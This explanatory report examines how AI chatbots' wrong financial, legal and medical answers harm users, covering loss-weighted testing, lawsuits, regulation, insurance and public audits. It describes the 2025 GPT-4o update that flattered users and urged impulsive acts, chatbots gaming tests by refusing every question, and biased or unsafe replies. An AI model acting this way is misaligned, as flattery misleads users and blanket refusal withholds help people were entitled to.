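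This result seems to conflict with Saturn's because the two studies tested different things. GPT-5.2 can give a 28-year-old good advice, such as building up savings and buying a diversified fund, and still get an allowance or a deadline wrong. The simulation covered spending, saving and investing but not insurance, housing or debt management. It also assumed that people followed the model's advice.

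The advice didn't benefit everyone equally. Simulated savers who followed answers to prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice had almost $100,000 less at 60 than those who followed answers to prompts from experienced users, a gap of 6 percent (Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*). The AI also advised women to hold fewer shares than it advised men to hold. About a third of that difference remained when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical prompts.

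Human advisers have similar faults. *AI Financial Advice* cites research showing that they are often expensive, sometimes give poor advice, may have conflicts of interest and advise men and women differently. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Rumpf and others, which found that language models gave far more weight to a client's appetite for risk than human advisers did, but answered less consistently. An adviser who answered Saturn's 121 questions from memory might well fail many of them under the same all-or-nothing rule. Human advisers also increasingly use AI themselves, as Saturn's customers do.

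When Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the free government service and companies that charge high fees. Which? pointed out that search engines have also carried advertisements for similar companies, so a web search doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

How much of a loss to attribute to a chatbot depends on what the person would have done without it. Many employees fail to claim all the money their employer would add to their pension, with or without a chatbot. But the man with the out-of-date scheme booklet had already thought to ask, and without the chatbot he might have emailed the payroll office and got the right answer. His loss of £1,200 a year is therefore attributable to the chatbot, unlike the low savings of someone who never asked.

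### How the companies responded

Google told Which? that 15 questions were not a representative sample. It also said its products remind users to double-check information and recommend consulting a professional on financial matters. OpenAI said ChatGPT's search tool gives links so that users can check its answers, and that its own testing with search on had produced different results. Microsoft said its AI services weren't designed to replace professional advice. Perplexity didn't reply. Neither Which? test included Anthropic's Claude.

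The tax companies described doing more to make their chatbots accurate. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the US tax authority, the chatbots generally draw on the tax code, official guidance and the companies' own experience, and accountants and tax lawyers review the material. In 2024 both companies still put disclaimers under their chatbots. In its disclaimer, H&R Block described its assistant as "still learning" and asked users to review all responses, according to WNYC Studios' *It's Time Again*.

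These reminders mostly leave the checking to the user, and they would help more if they appeared only on doubtful answers. Saturn found that models gave wrong answers in the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones. A warning may also mean that the user has to pay for a chatbot's mistake. Which? considers it unlikely that a taxpayer could overturn a penalty by pointing to a mistake made by the British tax authority's own chatbot, partly because the app repeatedly tells people to check the official guidance.

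None of the AI companies' replies to Which? gave an error rate for financial questions. Taha Choukhmane, one of the economists behind *AI Financial Advice*, says the field has no clear benchmark for good advice. This partly excuses the companies, since it is true of questions such as how many shares a 50-year-old should own, but not of factual ones such as the ISA limit.

### Why the more accurate chatbot can cost users more

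Google has a point about small samples, but a larger test could still mislead if it counted only right and wrong answers. Take two invented chatbots that each answer 100 questions:

| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 98% |
| Cost of each wrong answer | $5 | $2,000 |
| Total loss | $50 | $4,000 |
| **Expected loss per answer** | **$0.50** | **$40** |

A bank that chose by accuracy would buy bot B, and its customers would lose 80 times as much as with bot A. For customers to lose no more than with bot A, bot B could make only one such error in 4,000 answers, an accuracy of 99.975 percent.

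Rare, expensive errors are also easy to miss. Bot B has about a 13 percent chance of making no errors on a test of 100 questions, in which case it would appear perfect.

### How to build a loss-weighted test

A company can avoid both problems by checking more of the questions where mistakes are expensive and estimating what each mistake costs. Suppose our bank's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month, 5,000 of them about high-stakes subjects such as pensions, tax and debt (all figures here are invented). A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 high-stakes questions. The bank instead checks 500 high-stakes questions and 500 others, then scales each group's results up to the actual number of questions in that group.

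| | Everyday questions | High-stakes questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per month | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Answers checked | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong answers found | 40 (8%) | 10 (2%) |
| Average loss per wrong answer | £2 | £1,500 |
| Expected loss per answer | £0.16 | £30 |
| **Expected loss per month** | **£15,200** | **£150,000** |

The chatbot is more accurate on high-stakes questions than on everyday ones, but its errors on high-stakes questions cause 91 percent of the loss. If the bank halved the errors on everyday questions, overall accuracy would rise by 3.8 percentage points and customers would save £7,600 a month. Halving the errors on high-stakes questions would raise accuracy by only 0.05 points but save customers £75,000 a month. A team whose manager looks only at accuracy would therefore fix the everyday errors, even though fixing the high-stakes ones would save customers more.

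The estimate is based on only ten errors, so the true error rate on high-stakes questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.7 percent, and the monthly loss anywhere from roughly £70,000 to £270,000. Even the lower figure is far larger than the loss from everyday questions, which is enough reason to start with the high-stakes ones.

Experts should then label the answers, using the customer's circumstances and the current rules, and record which of the four kinds of failure they found. If the bank wants an AI model to do some of the grading, it should first check the model's grades against human ones. The FCA's *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and human scores in a pilot on simplifying financial language. The bank should also settle its questions and scoring rules before it sees any results, as *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) did for its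 main audit. Otherwise the bank will be tempted to redefine an awkward failure as a pass.

Estimating the loss is the hardest part. The amount at stake is only a starting point, because some users ignore the answer and others discover the mistake in time. A simple estimate is

expected loss = a × (1 − d) × c

where a is the chance that the user relies on the answer, d is the chance that she then discovers the error in time, and c is what it costs her compared with what she would have done without the chatbot. If half the people who got the wrong pension answer relied on it, and a fifth of those found out in time, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.8 × £1,200, or £480 a year each.

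The bank should also penalize refusals in its test, because savers who get no answer may stay in bad accounts. If it doesn't, a chatbot can score well by refusing every question.

The bank can replace some of these guesses with data on what its customers did next. Suppose that, in past conversations, 30 percent of savers who heard about the 4 percent account moved their money within three months, but only 2 percent of similar savers who got the wrong answer did. The wrong answer then kept about 28 in 100 savers from moving. If each of them lost £500 a year, the average loss per wrong answer was £140 a year. The bank should use old conversations for this estimate because, once it has found the error, it should write to the affected customers rather than watch them miss out on interest for three months.

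OpenAI or Google couldn't follow most users this way, because they don't see the users' bank accounts, but they could ask volunteers to report back later. Researchers without access to any conversations could ask people to write realistic questions, as *AI Financial Advice* did.

If a bank counts losses in pounds, a £5,000 mistake in a millionaire's portfolio counts fifty times as much as a £100 mistake that leaves someone unable to pay her rent, so the bank could end up protecting its richest customers first. It could limit this by also measuring losses as a share of income, and by treating outcomes such as eviction as failures that no average can offset. This matters especially for free chatbots, because they failed more often in Saturn's test and people who can't afford an adviser are likely to use them.

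A bank could run the whole test for far less than £150,000 a month. At half an hour per answer and £60 an hour, checking 1,000 answers would cost £30,000. But that would come out of the bank's own budget, while the £150,000 is its customers' money. The test would also leave the bank with a written estimate of how much its chatbot was costing customers, which a manager might prefer not to have if a customer later sued.

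## What lawsuits and regulators make companies pay for

The best-known case of a customer winning money over a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline's bereavement page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out refunds after the trip.

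Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied for the refund within a week and emailed the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. Moffatt went to the tribunal without a lawyer.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

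Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The requirements in English law are much the same, so our saver with £20,000 would face similar questions if she sued her bank.

| What the customer must prove | Moffatt | The saver |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed her a duty of care | Yes, as a customer | Probably, as a customer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | Yes, by the airline's own web page | Yes, if she can find the bank's old rates |
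| It made the statement negligently | Yes, it took too little care over the chatbot's accuracy | Probably, if its rate list was out of date |
| She reasonably relied on the statement | Yes, Moffatt booked flights and chased the refund | Hard to show, because she left her money where it was |
| Relying on it cost her money | C$650.88 | £500 a year |

Moffatt also had unusually good evidence. He had a screenshot of the answer, and an airline employee had quoted the bereavement fare by phone. He learned of the mistake when the airline refused to pay. Our saver has no such way to find out, because nobody will ever refuse her anything.

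Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt's loss was C$670.88 based on the ticket prices and taxes in the decision, but the tribunal awarded C$20 less than that because of two C$10 arithmetic errors. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves open whether the chatbot used AI. This hardly affects the result, since Rivers treated the chatbot like any other part of the website.

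Suppose the chatbot had given 10,000 customers the same answer and each had lost C$650.88, for a total of about C$6.5 million. If one in 1,000 claimed and won, the airline would pay ten customers about C$6,500 in all. If correcting the chatbot cost C$50,000, about 77 customers would have to win before the correction saved the airline money.

The airline would also profit from the other 9,990 customers, who never claimed. About C$616 of Moffatt's overpayment was fare and the rest was tax, so those customers would have paid Air Canada roughly C$6.2 million extra. Without the wrong answer, some of them might not have bought a ticket at the full price, as Moffatt said of the last-minute trip.

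### Defamation, deaths and bad advice

Larger claims against AI companies fall mostly into three groups.

| Type of claim | Who can prove the harm | What companies have paid | How visible the failure was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A named person or business, if somebody believed the falsehood | No damages in the American cases below; Meta has not disclosed its terms with Robby Starbuck | High for public figures, low for a local business until it sued |
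| Death and self-harm | Relatives who have the chat logs | Undisclosed sums in the Character.AI settlements | Very high once families sued |
| Wrong legal, medical or financial information | A user who kept the answer and can show that she followed it | C$812.02 to Moffatt | Usually low, unless someone died |

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

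*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the journalist had seen ChatGPT invent things before and worked out within 90 minutes that it had done so again. Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. The judge refused to treat a company as negligent merely because it knows its product makes mistakes. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert described its efforts against hallucination as industry-leading. The post points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court then judges it.

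Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Its sales staff noticed canceled contracts late in 2024, and former customers told them about the search results, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. One lost contract was worth $150,000. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

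Wolf River learned of the error only because customers told it why they had left, rather than simply choosing another installer. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac also alleges a specific loss. He is suing Google over an AI summary that called him a sex offender, and he says he lost a concert because of it, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

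The activist Robby Starbuck, whose complaint about Google's Gemma model came up at a Senate hearing, has sued Meta and Google. He dropped the Meta case in 2025 after a settlement under which he would advise the company on political bias in its AI. In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss his claim against Google (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). At this stage the judge had to accept his allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed him.

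Starbuck lists 22 false statements, including invented convictions and accusations of sexual assault. He claims that they reached 2,843,917 users and that Google engineered its AI to be biased against him, and his source for both claims is the AI. Google replied that he could hardly rely on a system he accuses of constant falsehood. The judge let both claims stand until the two sides exchange evidence. Starbuck also didn't need to show lost income, because Tennessee law, which Google wanted to apply, accepts emotional distress as an injury.

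Starbuck's best argument may be that he had already complained to Google. A public figure must prove that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and Starbuck says Google's lawyers received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. James Keene, a former FBI operative, makes a similar argument in another suit, alleging that AI Overviews kept describing him as a convicted murderer long after he told Google it was wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). People who never see a falsehood about themselves can't complain about it, so they can't make this argument.

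A Munich court went further in May 2026, holding Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), the court reasoned that Google must answer for Overviews because they compose new statements rather than passing on other people's, as a list of links does. The court also worried that victims would otherwise have no remedy. It backed its interim order with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. But the order only forbids Google to repeat particular claims, so Google could comply with a narrow patch like the block on Brian Hood's name.

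Courts disagree about how far a warning protects the company. OpenAI's disclaimers helped it against Walters. The Delaware judge gave Google's disclaimer no weight for now, because she had no evidence of what it said or whether users saw it. The Munich court, like Rivers in Moffatt's case, rejected the idea that users had a duty to check an answer that looked complete. The facts of the cases also differ, since a journalist who knows that ChatGPT invents things is in a different position from a passenger asking an airline about its own fares.

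### What bereaved families can prove

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI companion chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the terms or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not include the settlement amounts (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

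The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, are still suing OpenAI, which denies responsibility and argues that he misused ChatGPT. A California court has grouped their suit with similar ones as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August 2026 the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

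Unlike Walters, these families have suffered a terrible and undeniable loss. They also often have records of the conversations. Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias died at 15, told KQED that two words about human flourishing came up 32 times in just three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The families still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which is hard when a teenager was already struggling. So far, their cases have led to confidential settlements and sometimes product changes, but they haven't publicly established how much a company must pay for this kind of failure.

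### Wrong information

The parents suing over ChatGPT's schedule for stopping epilepsy medicine allege that it was in effect practicing medicine without a license, Law360 reports. If they win, developers will have a reason to test medical answers that look ordinary. But most wrong answers don't cause a death, and many of the legal theories in these cases don't cover lost money. Product liability generally requires an injury or damaged property. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, cover software but exclude purely financial loss. A saver who lost money because of a wrong answer would have to rely on contract, consumer law or negligent misrepresentation.

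When an AI system gives wrong legal information, the person who relied on it has sometimes paid. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The fine makes sense because lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite, but it gave OpenAI no direct financial reason to reduce such errors. Embarrassing headlines around the world may have given the company a reason to do so.

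### When a company advertises accuracy

Regulators can act against a company for making claims about its AI that it can't support, even before a customer is injured. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarizes patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. The two sides settled in September 2024.

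Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertised such figures again, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor support them. It also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products. The settlement concerned errors in medical summaries, which would not go viral and which patients would probably never read.

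The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a similar case against DoNotPay, which called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, issued in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. Two months later the FTC acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy, but the FTC cited independent testing that found 53 percent accuracy on general text.

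These cases push companies to measure errors that users can't see, the opposite of what reputation alone would do, but only if the companies make specific claims. A bank could avoid this pressure by advertising its chatbot as friendly and never publishing an error rate. Even if its chatbot were worse, it would then carry less legal risk than one whose maker had measured the errors and slightly exaggerated its accuracy.

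The newest state suits test a broader theory, that general assurances about a product can break the law. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 argue mainly that it made unfounded claims of safety, but also that it falsely presented ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", according to Bernard and Hendrix. Florida, which sued in June, alleges that OpenAI played down dangerous errors (the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026)). If courts accept the theory, staying vague will protect companies less. The October complaints mention poor tax advice, but their examples are mostly about violence, suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice. States have reason to lead with cases a jury will remember, even if they could also sue over small losses.

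### Reaching small, scattered losses

Our bank's 200,000 wrong answers about savings each year lead to only 20 successful claims. This would happen if, for example, one saver in 20 noticed the error, one in 50 of those made a claim, and one in ten of those won. Anything that makes the bank pay more has to raise one of these rates or bypass that step.

The table compares four ways of doing so. It assumes that with a free complaints service, one in ten of the savers who notice would complain, and half of those who complain would win. All the figures are invented.

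| Route to compensation | Savers paid per year | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Individual lawsuits | 20 | $20,000 |
| Free complaints service | 500 | $500,000 |
| Class action settled for 30% of losses | Up to 200,000 | $9 million |
| Duty to find and repay everyone affected | 200,000 | $30 million |

Correcting the answers would cost the bank $500,000 a year. Lawsuits by individuals give it little reason to spend that much, but the other routes could easily give it enough reason.

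A free complaints service can work well for a loss too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service charges customers nothing and can order a bank to pay. But a customer still has to notice the mistake, and the Mills Review found that formal routes to recourse don't cover advice from general-purpose chatbots.

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, so only one saver has to notice. Such a case is harder to bring over a chatbot's answers than over a misleading leaflet, because the chatbot may have worded its answer differently for each customer, and the bank can argue that each must prove separately that she relied on it. The bank's logs might show what each customer was told, but not whether she relied on it. Many American companies also require customers to go to arbitration individually, which can rule out a class action.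 An FTC study published in 2019 found a median claims rate of 9 percent in settlements that required people to file a claim. If the bank put the chance of a class action at 1 in 20 each year, the expected cost would be $450,000, slightly less than the cost of the repair.

A regulator can require the bank itself to look for harm, so that nobody outside has to notice it first. Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required British financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to monitor the results customers get. A firm that finds it has caused such harm must put it right, with compensation where appropriate, even if nobody has complained. This is the closest existing rule to the log check described for the pension company. Its weakness is that firms monitor themselves, and a bank that checks only 50 chats a year may find no harm even if it checks them in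 good faith.

Financial regulators can also make harm that customers don't notice very expensive for companies once it is established. British banks paid back about £38 billion for mis-selling payment protection insurance, which many borrowers didn't know they had bought. Getting that money back took years of complaints, court cases and advertising by claims companies. Still, individual losses of a few hundred or a few thousand pounds can eventually cost an industry far more than any scandal over a chatbot's rude replies.

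### What companies must report

New AI laws require some companies to report incidents, but the laws were written for much larger events than the failures that go unnoticed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after someone tampers with or steals a model, and a dangerous loss of control. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers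 would therefore not have to report wrong savings advice, even if it cost the public $2 billion.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on catastrophe but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Both states' laws place the reporting duty on large developers, and the bank that deployed the chatbot would have nothing to report under either.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which include death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A mistake that emptied someone's pension might qualify, but £500 in lost interest almost certainly would not. The reporting duties apply only to high-risk AI systems and the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk uses include credit scoring and pricing life insurance, but not a chatbot that answers questions about savings accounts.

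British financial firms report to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) how many complaints they receive. A bank whose chatbot misled 200,000 customers could still have an excellent record if those customers were satisfied and didn't complain.

### What insurers will cover

Unlike a saver, an insurer could in theory test the chatbot, estimate how often it is wrong and charge the bank accordingly. But liability insurance covers what the bank has to pay, not what its customers lose, so premiums would be low if the claims system left most losses uncompensated. If an insurer expected 20 claims of $1,000 a year over savings answers, it might charge $30,000 for cover. Correcting every answer would then save the bank at most $30,000 in premiums, while saving its customers $30 million.

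Some insurers would rather not cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover injury, property damage and some defamation claims, so the exclusions would affect a company facing an AI defamation suit, as Google is (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026), more than a bank sued over a savings rate. The bank would usually claim on its professional liability policy, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for those policies. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that insurers were increasingly interested in AI exclusions.

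Insurers particularly fear many claims at once, because one fault in a model used by thousands of companies could cause losses at all of them on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not a mistake by an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once. Exclusions could make companies more careful, because they would have to pay for errors themselves, but small companies may not know that their policy has changed.

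Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay if an AI system performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. An insurer can't sell such a policy until someone has measured the chatbot's accuracy, so a bank that needed the cover might run tests that no journalist or customer had asked for. But the policy wouldn't pay for the errors of a chatbot that was 85 percent accurate from the start, because it would be performing as expected.

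### Does liability change the order of repairs?

Courts reverse the public ranking of AI failures in one way. An absurd output can badly embarrass a company without giving anyone a legal claim, while a believable falsehood can support a large one. Walters lost partly because the only person who read ChatGPT's false statement didn't believe it. Wolf River has a serious case because its customers believed what Google told them. DPD's swearing chatbot drew public laughter but caused Beauchamp no loss he could have sued over. A company that feared only lawsuits would work on plausible errors about named people and businesses before bad language.

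The company would still have little reason to work on the savings answer, because a saver who never notices her loss can't hurt its reputation by posting about it or hold it liable by suing. Reputational and legal pressure also reinforce each other. Potential plaintiffs learn from news coverage that they may have a case, the coverage helps lawyers find them, and the lawsuit then brings more coverage.

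Liability can discourage a company from looking for errors. Starbuck is using his letters to argue that Google knew about the false statements and did nothing. A bank's written estimate of its customers' losses could be used against it in the same way. But this risk applies mainly to a company that finds an error and doesn't fix it. OpenAI's evidence of its work on hallucinations helped it win against Walters, and Air Canada lost after failing to show that it had taken reasonable care. A bank that tests its chatbot, fixes the errors it finds and repays its customers should be in a better legal position than one that never tested.

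The Consumer Duty gives a British bank that further push by requiring it to monitor outcomes even when nobody complains. If her bank's chatbot gives our saver a wrong answer about interest rates, the bank may later find the mistake and send her £500, but nobody has a duty to look for her if the same answer comes from ChatGPT.

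## When public pressure led to better protection

Public pressure has sometimes made companies fix failures that were harmful but not funny. The best-studied case predates today's chatbots and involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* reports 2017 tests of products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photos of members of parliament. All three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8 and 34.7 percent. On lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was zero and IBM's was 0.3 percent.

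This harm was hard to notice. A woman might notice that a program had got her gender wrong, but she couldn't tell that it made this mistake far more often with darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The table shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups. The highest rate was always for darker-skinned women.

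| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates fell too, so the companies didn't achieve this by making the software worse for everyone else.

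The comparison can't rule out that Amazon and Kairos were also improving, because nobody had tested them in 2017. The researchers also didn't choose the two companies at random. They added Amazon after learning that police used its software, and Kairos, a much smaller company, because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

The audit gave the companies it named information as well as bad publicity, so a private letter might have been enough to prompt the fixes. But Amazon, which the audit did not name, could have read the published results in February 2018 and tested its own product. In August, that product still misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions.

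Amazon's later results strengthen the case. In October 2019, after *Actionable Auditing* had named Amazon, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three companies on photos of 80 celebrities. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups was now 0.5 points at Amazon and 0.25 at Microsoft, but it was 19.1 at Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited for this task. Amazon's figures from the two years aren't directly comparable because the photos were different, but this was the second time that publicly audited companies had shown much smaller gaps than a company that hadn't been audited.

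*AI auditing* (2024), a review of audit research, similarly found that academic audits tend to bring the most observable changes when they publicly name a company and reach the press, activists and regulators. This finding may miss fixes that companies make after private conversations, since they have no reason to announce them.

Ordinary users can also start an audit. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how Twitter users tested whether the site's automatic image previews favored white faces. Twitter responded on its blog and committed to changing how it cropped images.

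### How flattery became embarrassing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the update got through the company's tests.

OpenAI trains its models with several "reward signals", which score the models' answers. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

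Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so its flattery looked like a success in the trial. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the model.

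OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Over the weekend, people shared screenshots of ChatGPT's extravagant praise and made fun of it. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this".

Neither account separates the effect of public ridicule from that of the company's own monitoring, which included user feedback. But users' ratings had favored the launch only days earlier, so the public complaints probably did a lot to change OpenAI's mind. Criticism may also have improved the company's explanation. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called the first account "paper thin", and Willison (2025), who also found it thin, welcomed the much more detailed one that followed.

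After the scandal over flattery, OpenAI said it would add flattery tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. The stronger rule against false information could help even people who had noticed neither the flattery nor the false information.

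This is the best example of reputational pressure protecting users from a subtle harm, but it depended on the harm becoming ridiculous. If the update had made ChatGPT only slightly too positive about users' pension plans, there would have been no screenshots worth sharing. Restoring the old version also removed only the extra flattery. ChatGPT had flattered people before the update, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that reports of it reinforcing users' delusions weren't new.

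It is hard to tell how much current models flatter people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, brought meaningful improvements. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety report for the models it put into ChatGPT in August 2026, gives no separate score for flattery. OpenAI may still test for it before each launch, but users can't see whether a new model did better or worse than the last one.

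### Self-harm and emotional reliance

OpenAI changed its tests again after families began suing over suicides. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced that OpenAI would test every future model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, in addition to its existing tests for suicide and self-harm. Emotional reliance here means an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

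OpenAI published several measures of an update it had made that month:

| Subject | Acceptable replies on difficult test cases, August version | Same test, October version | Estimated fall in bad replies in real conversations | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
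| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians' figures are the most reassuring because they don't depend on an AI grader, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians, who agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The improvements they found look smaller than those in the automated tests, but the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

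To make these estimates, OpenAI had to look for harm in conversations that nobody had complained about. It estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. That would be 750,000 people a week, based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that April. The search resembles the log check that would have found the pension company's error, and it shows that a company will do this kind of check under enough pressure.

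OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance in the spring, so the idea didn't come from public pressure. The work wasn't part of the release process then, but it was by October. Many teams have worrying results that don't stop a launch, so getting such measurements added to the release process may be one of the most useful effects of bad publicity.

OpenAI also made changes outside the model. It said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations showing acute distress to models that reason before answering, because those models follow safety rules more consistently. A later update let ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that this increased safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases.

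A poor result on a required test doesn't always stop a launch. In August 2026, 90.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policy, a statistically significant drop from its predecessor's 96.7 percent. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies in trials with real users.

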